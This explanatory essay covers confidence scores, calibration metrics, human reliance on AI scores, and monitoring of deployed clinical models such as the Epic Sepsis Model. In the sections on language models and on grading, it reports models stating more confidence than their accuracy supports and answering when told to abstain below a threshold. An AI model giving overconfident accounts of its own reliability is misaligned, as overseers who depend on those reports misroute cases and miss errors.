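Checking every output of a good model can add more errors than it removes, so an overseer needs to know which outputs to check. Many models attach a confidence score to each output, for example "bleed, 90%". Low scores can direct her to the outputs most likely to be wrong, provided that the wrong outputs get the low scores. Sending her those cases helps only if she also does better on them than the model.

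### Where the score comes from

A classifier, which is a model that chooses from a fixed list of answers, computes a raw score z for each answer. It then converts the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1, usually with a formula called softmax:

p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The model's confidence is the highest of these probabilities. If the raw scores are 3 for "bleed" and 1 for "no bleed", the confidence in "bleed" is 88%.

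Language models compute similar probabilities for each next piece of text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured a model's confidence on multiple-choice questions by the probabilities it assigned to the letters A to D. For questions with short written answers, they gave the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true". Providers of commercial models often don't disclose these probabilities.

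An outsider can instead ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. According to *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a model that lacks the knowledge to answer may give incompatible answers to the same question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. But agreement doesn't reveal an error that the model repeats. When they asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, the same model answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, although the right answer is 1. Comparing different models can expose an error that only one of them makes, but models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

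The simplest method is to ask the language model how sure it is. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models. On one of their tests, ordinary chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of cases, much as people do. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did so in 61.1%. For the three models that allowed a comparison, stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated than the internal probabilities, even though the rounding makes it look like a guess. Internal probabilities can be misleading when a model reasons in writing, because once the text contains "therefore the answer should be C", the letter C becomes very probable as the next piece of text, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

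### Calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

Of all the outputs with a confidence of 80%, for instance, 80% should be correct. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error. One sorts N outputs into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct outputs there, and averages the differences, weighting each bin by its number of outputs n_m:

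ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Suppose a model gives 600 outputs a confidence of 95% and gets 90% of them right, and gives 400 outputs a confidence of 70% and gets 72% right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.038. The model is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, but the ECE doesn't show this. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If all 1,000 outputs go into a single bin, the two deviations partly cancel and the ECE falls to 0.022, although the model hasn't changed.

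The Brier score, which doesn't require bins, is the average of (p − y)², where p is the model's stated confidence and y is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If a model is right 70% of the time on some kind of question, it gets its best expected score on those questions by stating 70% confidence. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

### A calibrated score that cannot find a single error

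A model that gives every output a confidence of 90% and is right on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. Its confidence score is still useless for finding errors, because the wrong outputs have the same 90% as the correct ones.

The missing property is the ability to rank correct outputs above wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means that every correct output ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The model that always gives 90% has an AUC of 0.5.

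A second model is also right on 900 of 1,000 outputs. It gives 97.5% confidence to 800 outputs, of which 20 are wrong, and 60% confidence to the other 200, of which 80 are wrong. Both models are perfectly calibrated and equally accurate, but the second has an AUC of 0.83, and four fifths of its errors are among the outputs it gave 60% confidence.

This makes a large difference to the overseer from the earlier examples, who rejects 60% of wrong outputs and 5% of correct ones. With the first model, she has to check every output. She corrects 60 errors but spoils 45 correct outputs, leaving 85 errors. With the second model, she can check only the 200 low-confidence outputs. She corrects 48 errors and spoils 6 correct outputs, leaving 58 errors. She does a fifth of the work and leaves fewer errors because she no longer reviews the outputs that are nearly always right. This assumes that she judges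 the doubtful outputs as well as the rest, which experiments give some reason to question.

A model's confidence scores can rank its outputs well without being calibrated. If a model gave every correct output a score of 99% and every wrong one 98%, an overseer who took the scores at face value would trust everything, while one who sorted the outputs by score would find every error. A hospital that can review only 200 scans a day needs good ranking more than calibration, because it reviews the 200 with the lowest scores. It also needs calibration to know whether 200 is enough.

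### Why confidence can stay high on unfamiliar cases

Softmax compares a model's possible answers only with each other. If someone feeds a knee scan into a model whose only answers are "bleed" and "no bleed", the two probabilities still add up to 100%, because the model has no third answer for a scan that isn't of a head. The confidence can even be very high, because it depends on the difference between the raw scores. A difference of 2 gives 88% confidence, and a difference of 6 gives 99.8%. An unfamiliar feature, such as a bright metal implant, may produce a large difference because the model learned to treat brightness as a sign of blood.

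Calibration also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose that five in six of the scans a model scores at 90% confidence come from ordinary emergency patients, on whom it is right 96% of the time. The rest come from patients who have just had brain surgery, on whom it is right 60% of the time. The model is right on 90% of these scans overall, so the score is calibrated. If a ward for patients recovering from brain surgery then adopts the model, it will be right on only 60% of the scans it scores at 90%. This difference between the cases a model is used on and those it was trained and tested on is called distribution shift, and an operator cannot detect it from the scores alone.

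A language model's text can hide the model's uncertainty. If a model has no information about someone's birthday, it may spread its probability over all 365 dates, which is well calibrated. But when it generates an answer, it has to pick one date, and that date looks as definite as Einstein's birthday would. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower limit for such errors under simplified assumptions. After pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, its error rate on arbitrary facts should be at least about the share of those facts that appeared exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appeared only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

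Michael and colleagues measured how much models' stated confidence falls as questions get harder. In their test, LifeEval, a model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers could calculate the true probability from US mortality tables.

| Permitted distance from the truth | Average stated confidence | True probability |
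|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

On LifeEval, confidence fell on the harder questions, but by much less than accuracy, even though the questions themselves made the difficulty plain. Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the hard-easy effect. LifeEval is only indirect evidence about distribution shift, because its questions vary in difficulty rather than familiarity, and models may well have seen mortality tables in training.

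### How well calibrated are current language models?

Across the question sets in the same preregistered study, the models' stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy averaged 79%. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test and on judging whether a given answer was made up. On science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did well, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

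The averages hide large differences between models. On LifeEval, the five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037 and the six chat models 0.150, although the two groups' guesses were about equally good. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. On this task, an overseer could have learned a good deal from the reasoning models' stated confidence but little from that of Claude Haiku 3, which averaged 79.8% when the true figure was 53.0%.

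Somewhat newer models show a similar spread. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some questions required arithmetic, some required spatial reasoning, and some asked for an exact word from a well-known book. A fourth group asked for facts that one could hardly know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both with 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, with 0.367, although it was one of the newest. Nearly all its confidence scores were either close to 25% or above 80%.

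ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat a low Brier score as good calibration, which is only partly right. A model also lowers its Brier score by being more accurate or by separating right answers from wrong ones better. In the example above, the model that always gives 90% has a Brier score of 0.09 and the more useful one 0.0675, although both are perfectly calibrated. Claude Opus 4.6 in fact understated its accuracy on all four kinds of question. For an overseer this matters less than it sounds, because its answers were also right more often the higher its confidence. The study's human benchmark, a Brier score of 0.105, comes from a single volunteer and says little about people in general.

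More reasoning seems to help up to a point. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, and was 0.121 at high. With only 200 questions, the last two are practically the same. Neither study tested models as they are used in a hospital or an office, so anyone relying on the scores has to check them for their own model and task.

### Training and grading that reward guessing

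After pretraining, developers train language models further on ratings of their answers by people or other models. This can damage calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4, which show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before this later training and clearly less so afterwards. One explanation, from *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale (2025)*, is that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible invention can earn more reward than "I don't know". The damage isn't inevitable, though, since the reasoning models that did well on LifeEval had also been through later training.

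Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that tests also reward guessing over admitting uncertainty when accuracy is the headline measure. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests that the same researchers examined for their 2025 preprint gave no credit for "I don't know". On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

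The remedy they propose is to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the deduction in the question. If a model should answer only when it is more than t confident, a wrong answer has to cost t/(1 − t) points. The expected score of an answer that is right with probability p is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the deduction is 3 points, and for t = 0.9 it is 9.

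Kalai and colleagues tried equivalent instructions on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Whether a wrong answer lost 3 points or 9, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. This means that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right with the 3-point deduction, and fewer than 90% with the 9-point deduction. An overseer who tells such a model to answer only when it is 90% sure therefore can't assume that 90% of its answers are right.

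They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines to answer if the two answers disagree. When the instructions stated no deduction for errors, this reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy has a reason to leave it out. When the instructions stated how errors would count, the safeguard improved the score at every level of deduction. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, so they had seen such incentives firsthand. Their experiment shows that grading can favour or discourage a safeguard, but it does not show how much of today's overconfidence comes from grading.

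### What people do with the score

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction, then decided whether to keep it or use the model's. The model was right in 75% of the cases and the participants in 65%. Half of the participants also saw how many times out of ten the model was right on similar people, a score that the researchers had checked for calibration.

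Participants who saw the model's confidence score used its prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, while the others relied on it about equally at every level. But their final predictions were no more accurate. People had mostly agreed with the model anyway in the high-confidence cases. The low-confidence cases were hard for people too, and participants were less accurate than the model on them. This is a plausible explanation for the result, although with 36 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small gain. A low score can identify cases where the model is weak, but the overseer may be no better at them.

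Users of a chatbot seldom see a score at all and have to judge from the text. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, 301 people read a language model's answer with its explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The models' internal confidence had an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78, but the participants who read the models' ordinary explanations reached only 0.59 to 0.60. One can translate these figures into the sensitivity d′, under the same bell-curve assumption as before:

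d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

The models' probabilities distinguished correct from incorrect answers with a d′ of about 1.0, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for participants' judgments. Most of the information about errors in those probabilities never reached participants. On multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated the models' accuracy.

Longer explanations raised participants' confidence in the answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC at this was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", a difference too small to count as real. An overseer who finds a detailed answer more convincing is therefore responding to its detail, which has little to do with whether it is right.

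The researchers then looked only at the trials in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, with "I am not sure" for low confidence and "I am sure" for high. In those trials, participants judged the model's answers considerably more accurately, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. When participants in the multiple-choice experiments departed from the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could now recognise a doubtful answer but could not provide a better one. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, are now old. The researchers also chose questions from all levels of confidence, so the exact figures would differ in ordinary use.

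Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that a perfectly calibrated score can still lead an expert who knows things the model doesn't to wrong decisions, even if her own judgement is sound. Suppose a surgeon should operate only if the chance of a bleed is above 80%. She has her own suspicion, strong or weak, and an AI system's estimate of that chance. The table shows how many of 200 patients turn out to have a bleed.

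| | AI estimate 60% | AI estimate 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Strong suspicion | 45 of 50 (90%) | 36 of 50 (72%) |
| Weak suspicion | 15 of 50 (30%) | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| All patients | 60 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

The AI's estimates of the chance of a bleed are calibrated, and patients whom the surgeon strongly suspects of having a bleed do have one more often. But when her suspicion is strong, she should operate at an estimate of 60% and not at 70%. This can happen if the 70% estimates rest on signs she has also seen, so her suspicion adds little. At 60%, her suspicion comes from the patient's history, which the AI lacks, so it adds more. No sensible person would guess this rule. Anyone who becomes more willing to operate as the estimate rises will make the wrong decision for either the 60% group or the 70% group.

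Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez therefore want scores to be aligned with the person's own confidence. If one case has a higher score than another, and her confidence in it is the same or higher, the true chance of the outcome should never be lower. One way to do this is to calibrate the scores separately for each level of her confidence, which requires her to record her own judgement before she sees the AI's.

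In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) used a card game with 703 participants to test whether an AI's stated confidence helps people more when it fits their own. Each participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a randomly drawn card was red or black, and could revise the guess after seeing the AI's calibrated probability of red. The researchers varied how well the AI's probabilities fit people's own confidence by choosing which cards people saw. When the fit was good, people who started with the wrong guess ended with the best one at least 15 percentage points more often than when the fit was bad.

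That comparison changed what people knew, which an employer can't do with a radiologist. In a fourth group, the researchers left the cards unchanged and adjusted the AI's scores instead. The largest misalignment fell from 0.20 to 0.12, but people chose the best guess only about 2 percentage points more often. This modest gain is the better guide to what adjusting scores might achieve in practice.

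### Handing doubtful cases to a person

An organisation can also use the score to decide who decides. The model handles the cases on which it is confident, and a person takes the rest. If nothing but a calibrated score is available, a fixed threshold is the best rule, and the threshold follows from comparing expected costs. Let p be the model's confidence, h the person's error rate on such cases, and c the cost of a review, measured as a fraction of the cost of an error. The case should go to the person if:

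1 − p > h + c

Suppose a model's confidence in a case is 0.85, a person is wrong on 10% of such cases, and the time she spends reviewing one counts as 0.02 of an error. The model should hand the case over, because its 0.15 chance of error is greater than the person's total of 0.12. In 1,000 such cases, the model would make 150 errors, while the person would make 100 and her time would count as another 20. The threshold is a confidence of 0.88, where the two totals are equal.

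Under this rule, the calibrated model that always gives 90% confidence never hands over a case, because its 0.10 chance of error is below the 0.12 threshold. All 100 of its errors remain. The other calibrated model hands over its 200 doubtful cases, which reduces the total to 40 errors, 20 made by the model and 20 by the person. The reviews count as another 4 errors.

The value of h has to be estimated from cases like the one in question. A person who is wrong on 10% of all cases may be wrong on 14% of those where the model's confidence is 0.85. Zhang and colleagues found that such cases were harder for people too. With the 14% error rate, 0.15 is less than 0.16, so the model should keep the case. The rule also assumes that the person judges the case independently. If she sees the model's answer first and tends to follow it, her error rate on these cases moves towards the model's.

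An overconfident score makes the rule fail without anyone noticing. Suppose the model is right on 85% of a group of cases but gives them a confidence of 0.94, a gap equal to the average that Michael and colleagues measured. The rule compares the implied error rate of 0.06 with the handover threshold of 0.12 and leaves the cases with the model. The model then makes 150 errors in every 1,000 cases, when handing them over would have been only as bad as 120 errors. The person can't correct this because she never sees the cases.

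Underconfidence wastes the operator's time. On the easiest LifeEval questions, the models stated 80.5% confidence but were right 92.0% of the time. With the same 0.88 threshold, the rule would send these questions to a person who is wrong more often than the model. The gap was larger on the hardest questions, where the models stated 34.2% confidence and were right 9.6% of the time, but it would do no harm because both figures are far below 0.88. A low expected calibration error (ECE) over all cases is therefore poor reassurance if the errors lie close to 0.88, where they can put cases on the wrong side of the threshold.

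The organisation can fix the rule by replacing the stated confidence with the accuracy it has measured for each score. It then treats a score of 0.94 as 0.85 if that is how often such outputs proved correct. Measuring an accuracy of 85% to within 3 percentage points takes about 540 cases with known answers at that score. These have to include cases the rule leaves to the model, which nobody would otherwise have checked. The organisation will need to repeat the measurement if the model's performance changes.

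## How does anyone find out that a deployed model has stopped being reliable?

Accuracy figures measured before or just after a model's launch go out of date, and the person who works with the model every day may not notice. Suppose a radiologist reads 20 head scans a day with a model that is right 95% of the time. On average she will see one wrong output a day, or two if the model's accuracy falls to 90%. The daily number varies, though, so 26% of days will have two or more errors at 95% accuracy, and 39% will have one or none at 90%. She also misses some errors. If she rejects 60% of wrong outputs and 5% of correct ones, like the overseer in the earlier examples, the drop in accuracy raises her rejections only from about 1.6 a day to 2.1.

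Ten such radiologists read 1,000 scans in a working week. Together they would see about 100 of the model's errors instead of 50. Chance alone would rarely push the count above 65, so anyone who combined their counts could tell that the model had become less accurate. In the head-scan example that Gaube and colleagues use, a clinical safety officer is responsible for watching for such drift. To do this, the officer has to know which outputs were wrong, which is often difficult.

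### What can change after deployment

Decline seems to be common. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* cites an analysis of 32 datasets from four industries in which 91% of the models got worse with age. To see what can go wrong, let X be the inputs and Y the correct answer. How often each combination of the two occurs is

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

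The distribution of inputs, P(X), can change while the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an urban hospital that takes over rural practices. The model may then be wrong more often without getting worse on any one kind of patient, as in the earlier example of the brain surgery ward.

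The relation between inputs and correct answers, P(Y | X), can also change. Once many patients take statins, the same risk factors lead to fewer heart attacks, and a model trained on older data predicts too many. The relation also changes when a disease becomes more or less common. Suppose a sign appears in 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. If 10% of patients are ill, half of those with the sign have the disease. If only 2% are ill, the share drops to 16%, even though the sign is as common as before within each group.

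Finally, the records can change while the patients stay the same. A software update may alter the definition of a variable the model uses, or a hospital may adopt new diagnostic codes. Such changes can also affect the answers the hospital uses to check the model. Finlayson and colleagues note that doctors documented sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that damages organs, more often after payment rules favoured that diagnosis. The remedy depends on the cause. If an update has corrupted an input, the hospital should repair the input, because retraining would only fit the model to the faulty data.

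Staff can notice a change in a model's alerts without knowing whether the model has become less reliable. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model because nurses said there were too many. Finlayson and colleagues attribute the excess to a change in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. Daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634. However, hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker, and the study did not measure whether the alerts were right. The model may have become less reliable, or it may have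 responded correctly to sicker patients. The nurses noticed the extra alerts because they were interrupted by them, and would have been much less likely to notice if the model had stopped flagging patients with sepsis.

### Late, missing and altered answers

To measure a model's reliability, someone has to compare its outputs with the correct answers, which may not be available until later. If a model predicts whether patients will survive for 30 days, no one can measure its accuracy until a month has passed. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests also checking how well the model's scores predict five-day survival, as an early warning. The warning is useful only if whatever makes the scores worse at predicting 30-day survival also makes them worse at predicting five-day survival.

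In other cases, the operator never learns whether the model was right. A bank finds out whether an applicant would have repaid a loan only if it lends the money. If its model starts to refuse good applicants, repayment figures for those who do get loans may even improve. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, call outcomes observed only for some cases selective labels. They propose a way to estimate a model's error in a new setting when outcomes are missing in this way and the inputs have also changed. On intensive-care records, their estimates were closer to the true error than those from methods that correct for only one of the two problems. The method assumes that recorded features explain who received a label, so it can go wrong if, for example, loan officers relied on impressions that they didn't write down.

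Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome used to check it. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and doctors treat those 100 and prevent half of the illnesses the model correctly predicted.

| | Without treatment | With treatment after alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an alert who fall ill | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Other patients who fall ill | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
| Alerts that appear correct | 60% | 30% |
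| Illnesses the model appears to find | 75% | 60% |

The model hasn't changed, but it looks much worse, and the more lives the treatment saves, the worse it looks. A hospital that took the right-hand column at face value might withdraw a useful model. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, correct for this by estimating how much the alerts changed the overall rate of illness:

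true share of correct alerts = observed share − (change in illness rate / share of patients with an alert)

In the example, the alerts lowered the rate of illness by 30 in 1,000, so the true share of correct alerts is 0.30 + 0.03/0.10 = 0.60. The hospital never sees the 30 prevented illnesses, so it has to estimate their number from how many more patients received treatment and how well the treatment works. If it estimates 20, it will calculate a share of 0.50. The estimate also assumes that nothing unrecorded affected both who received treatment and who fell ill, which no one can test. Ansari and colleagues showed that the correction works in simulations, where they knew the truth.

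The hospital could avoid the problem by withholding alerts about randomly chosen patients. This gives a clean measurement, but once doctors rely on the alerts, withholding them may put those patients at risk.

Acting on a prediction can also make a model look better. Researchers often identify sepsis from records partly by whether doctors ordered cultures and gave antibiotics. If a doctor does both because of an alert, the alert is more likely to count as correct.

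### How many labelled cases it takes

Suppose the hospital can obtain correct answers. It still needs enough of them to tell a real fall in accuracy from bad luck. If a model's accuracy used to be p₀ and has fallen to p₁, the number of labelled cases needed to detect this is about

n = [(1.96·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall (the test's power). For a fall from 95% to 90%, n is about 185. In a sample of that size, the hospital would expect 9 errors before the fall and 18 or 19 after it. Detecting a smaller fall takes far more cases, about 1,030 for a fall from 95% to 93%. The formula assumes that the hospital knows the old accuracy exactly. If it has to estimate that from a sample too, it needs about 435 cases from each period to detect the fall to 90%.

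If a group makes up 4% of cases, a random sample needs about 4,600 labelled cases to include 185 from that group. The hospital can avoid most of this labelling by choosing 185 cases directly from the group, but only if someone has thought to look at that group and the records identify its members.

Overall accuracy changes little when a model fails badly on a small group of people. If accuracy drops from 95% to 60% in a group that makes up 4% of cases, and stays at 95% for everyone else, overall accuracy falls only to 93.6%. Detecting that drop in a random sample takes about 2,000 labelled cases, while fewer than ten from the group itself would usually be enough.

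A hospital that runs such a test every week can also expect two or three false alarms a year from a model that hasn't changed. A cumulative sum chart, a method from factory quality control, instead combines results from successive weeks. With 100 labelled cases a week, the hospital might subtract 7.5 from each week's error count, add the result to a running total, reset the total to zero whenever it goes negative, and investigate when it reaches 10. At 95% accuracy, the total mostly stays near zero. At 90%, it grows by about 2.5 a week and reaches the limit after about four weeks. The chart suits small, lasting declines, but after a sudden collapse, waiting for the next weekly entry may take too long.

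### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hundreds of US hospitals were using the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model when University of Michigan researchers, including Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh, published a test of it in 2021. They examined 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. The model's AUC (here, the chance that a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without) was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an account from the university's health policy institute, IHPI.

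Much of the gap arose because the two sides defined success differently. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Michigan used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh objected that a model trained to recognise cases doctors have already recognised does little for the patients they miss. He did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

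The model raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays, yet missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case, even if they evaluated each patient only at the first alert. Only 7% of all patients with sepsis were both flagged by the model and not given antibiotics in time by their doctors.

None of this shows that the model had deteriorated, because it may never have worked better at Michigan. Nobody could tell that from the developer's figures. Results elsewhere ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 across external tests of the first version, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

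Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems and found that it did better than the first version at all four. To compare sites, they chose the alert threshold at which the model found 60% of sepsis cases.

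| Health system | AUC | Score needed for an alert | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A hospital that copied its alert threshold from another could therefore get very different results. At Michigan, the model would have found fewer than 60% of cases with a threshold of 37 instead of 14. The model also did worse at the two systems whose data came only from large specialist centres, where patients tended to develop sepsis later and had more complicated illnesses.

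The number of alerts remains a problem. Staff would face 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours, unless the hospital silenced repeats. The AUCs may also be too high, because the second version was already prompting doctors to act during the test. Wong and colleagues found no change in the rate of recorded sepsis after its introduction, which makes a large distortion less likely. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version as of August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

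### A good average that hides a weak group

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. For over five months, the model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes. Clinicians did not see the scores, so the scores could not influence treatment. Across 198,494 encounters, the AUC was 0.89.

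Among patients admitted from the emergency department, it was only 0.75. These patients made up 22% of encounters and 74% of the sepsis cases. Another 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and almost none of those patients had sepsis. The average is probably high in large part because it is easy to rank very ill patients above people who are well enough to go home. A doctor on the ward, however, has to distinguish between patients who are all ill enough to be in hospital.

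Dutta and colleagues tracked the model's average performance week by week and found no decline. The model had been weak on some types of patient from the start, so only a breakdown by patient type could reveal the problem.

In their study, the AUC also depended on the definition used as ground truth. The same scores gave an AUC of 0.94 under the definition US hospitals use for quality reporting, 0.89 under the one common in clinical research, and 0.85 under the one the national public health agency designed for surveillance. A hospital that changed its definition halfway through a year could see its AUC fall by 0.09 with no change in the model or the patients.

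### Alarms and estimates without labels

Since labels are slow and expensive, many organisations watch the inputs instead. A drift alarm compares recent inputs with an older reference set. One common measure, the population stability index, sorts a feature such as age into bins and compares each bin's share in the new data, a, with its share in the reference data, b:

PSI = Σ (a − b) · ln(a / b)

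If the two sets have identical shares, the index is 0. If the share of patients over 65 rises from 40% to 55%, the index is 0.09. But chance can produce the same value. With ten bins, a large reference set and no real change, the index averages about 0.09 for a batch of 100 patients and about 0.009 for a batch of 1,000. This helps to explain why *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), which simulated 30 days of monitoring, found frequent false alarms in batches of fewer than about 200 cases.

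Monitoring more features produces more false alarms. If a hospital tests 20 unrelated features a day at the 5% level, it will get at least one false alarm on 64% of days. It can use a stricter level, such as 0.25% (5% divided by 20), but this makes real changes easier to miss. If it accepts the false alarms, engineers may start to ignore alarms.

A real change in the inputs may also do no harm. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, a paper on monitoring chest X-ray models, distinguishes between changes that a test can detect, changes that affect information the model uses, and changes that make its results worse. For example, a new scanner may alter the background of every image without affecting any diagnosis. Conversely, a model's outputs can look stable under a change that later causes failures in a subgroup. An input alarm gives no warning if only the correct answers change, as when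 a new treatment prevents heart attacks in patients whose records look like those of earlier patients.

Other methods try to estimate accuracy itself. The simplest is to average the model's confidence. If 1,000 outputs have an average confidence of 92%, about 920 should be correct, provided the model is still well calibrated when the cases change. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, point out that models' overconfidence is often worse when one answer is rare. A single correction for all outputs may then make the confidence accurate for "no bleed" but leave it far off for "bleed". Their method, MOVAL, uses a separate correction for each possible answer, and they report accurate estimates under several kinds of shift. But fitting the corrections requires cases with known answers, and the corrections may become wrong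 if the relation between confidence and accuracy changes.

A second approach, importance weighting, estimates a model's current accuracy without new labels by reusing old labelled cases and giving more weight to the kinds that have become more common. The model described earlier was right on 96% of ordinary emergency patients and 60% of patients recovering from brain surgery. With five ordinary patients for every surgical one, it was right 90% of the time. If the two kinds become equally common, each old ordinary case gets a weight of 0.6 and each old surgical case a weight of 3, and the estimated accuracy falls to 78%.

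*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that methods of this kind commonly assume that P(Y | X) has stayed the same. If surgeons begin to use a material that looks like blood on a scan, and accuracy on their patients drops to 40%, true overall accuracy is 68% but the estimate remains 78%. Importance weighting also can't help with a kind of patient missing from the old data, because there are no cases to weight. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) notes that if the new cases may differ from the old ones in any way at all, estimating accuracy becomes an ill-posed problem, which the data alone cannot settle. A hospital can still use alarms and estimates to decide where to collect its next 185 labels, but it shouldn't rely on them as a reason to stop collecting labels.

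### How many hospitals check

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report a survey of US hospitals for the federal health department. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their patient record systems. Of those hospitals, 82% had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, and 79% had monitored or evaluated some after introducing them. Far fewer did so for all or most of their models.

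| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | All or most models | Some or few models |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated accuracy | 71% | 11% |
| Evaluated bias | 57% | 17% |
| Monitored or evaluated after introduction | 58% | 20% |

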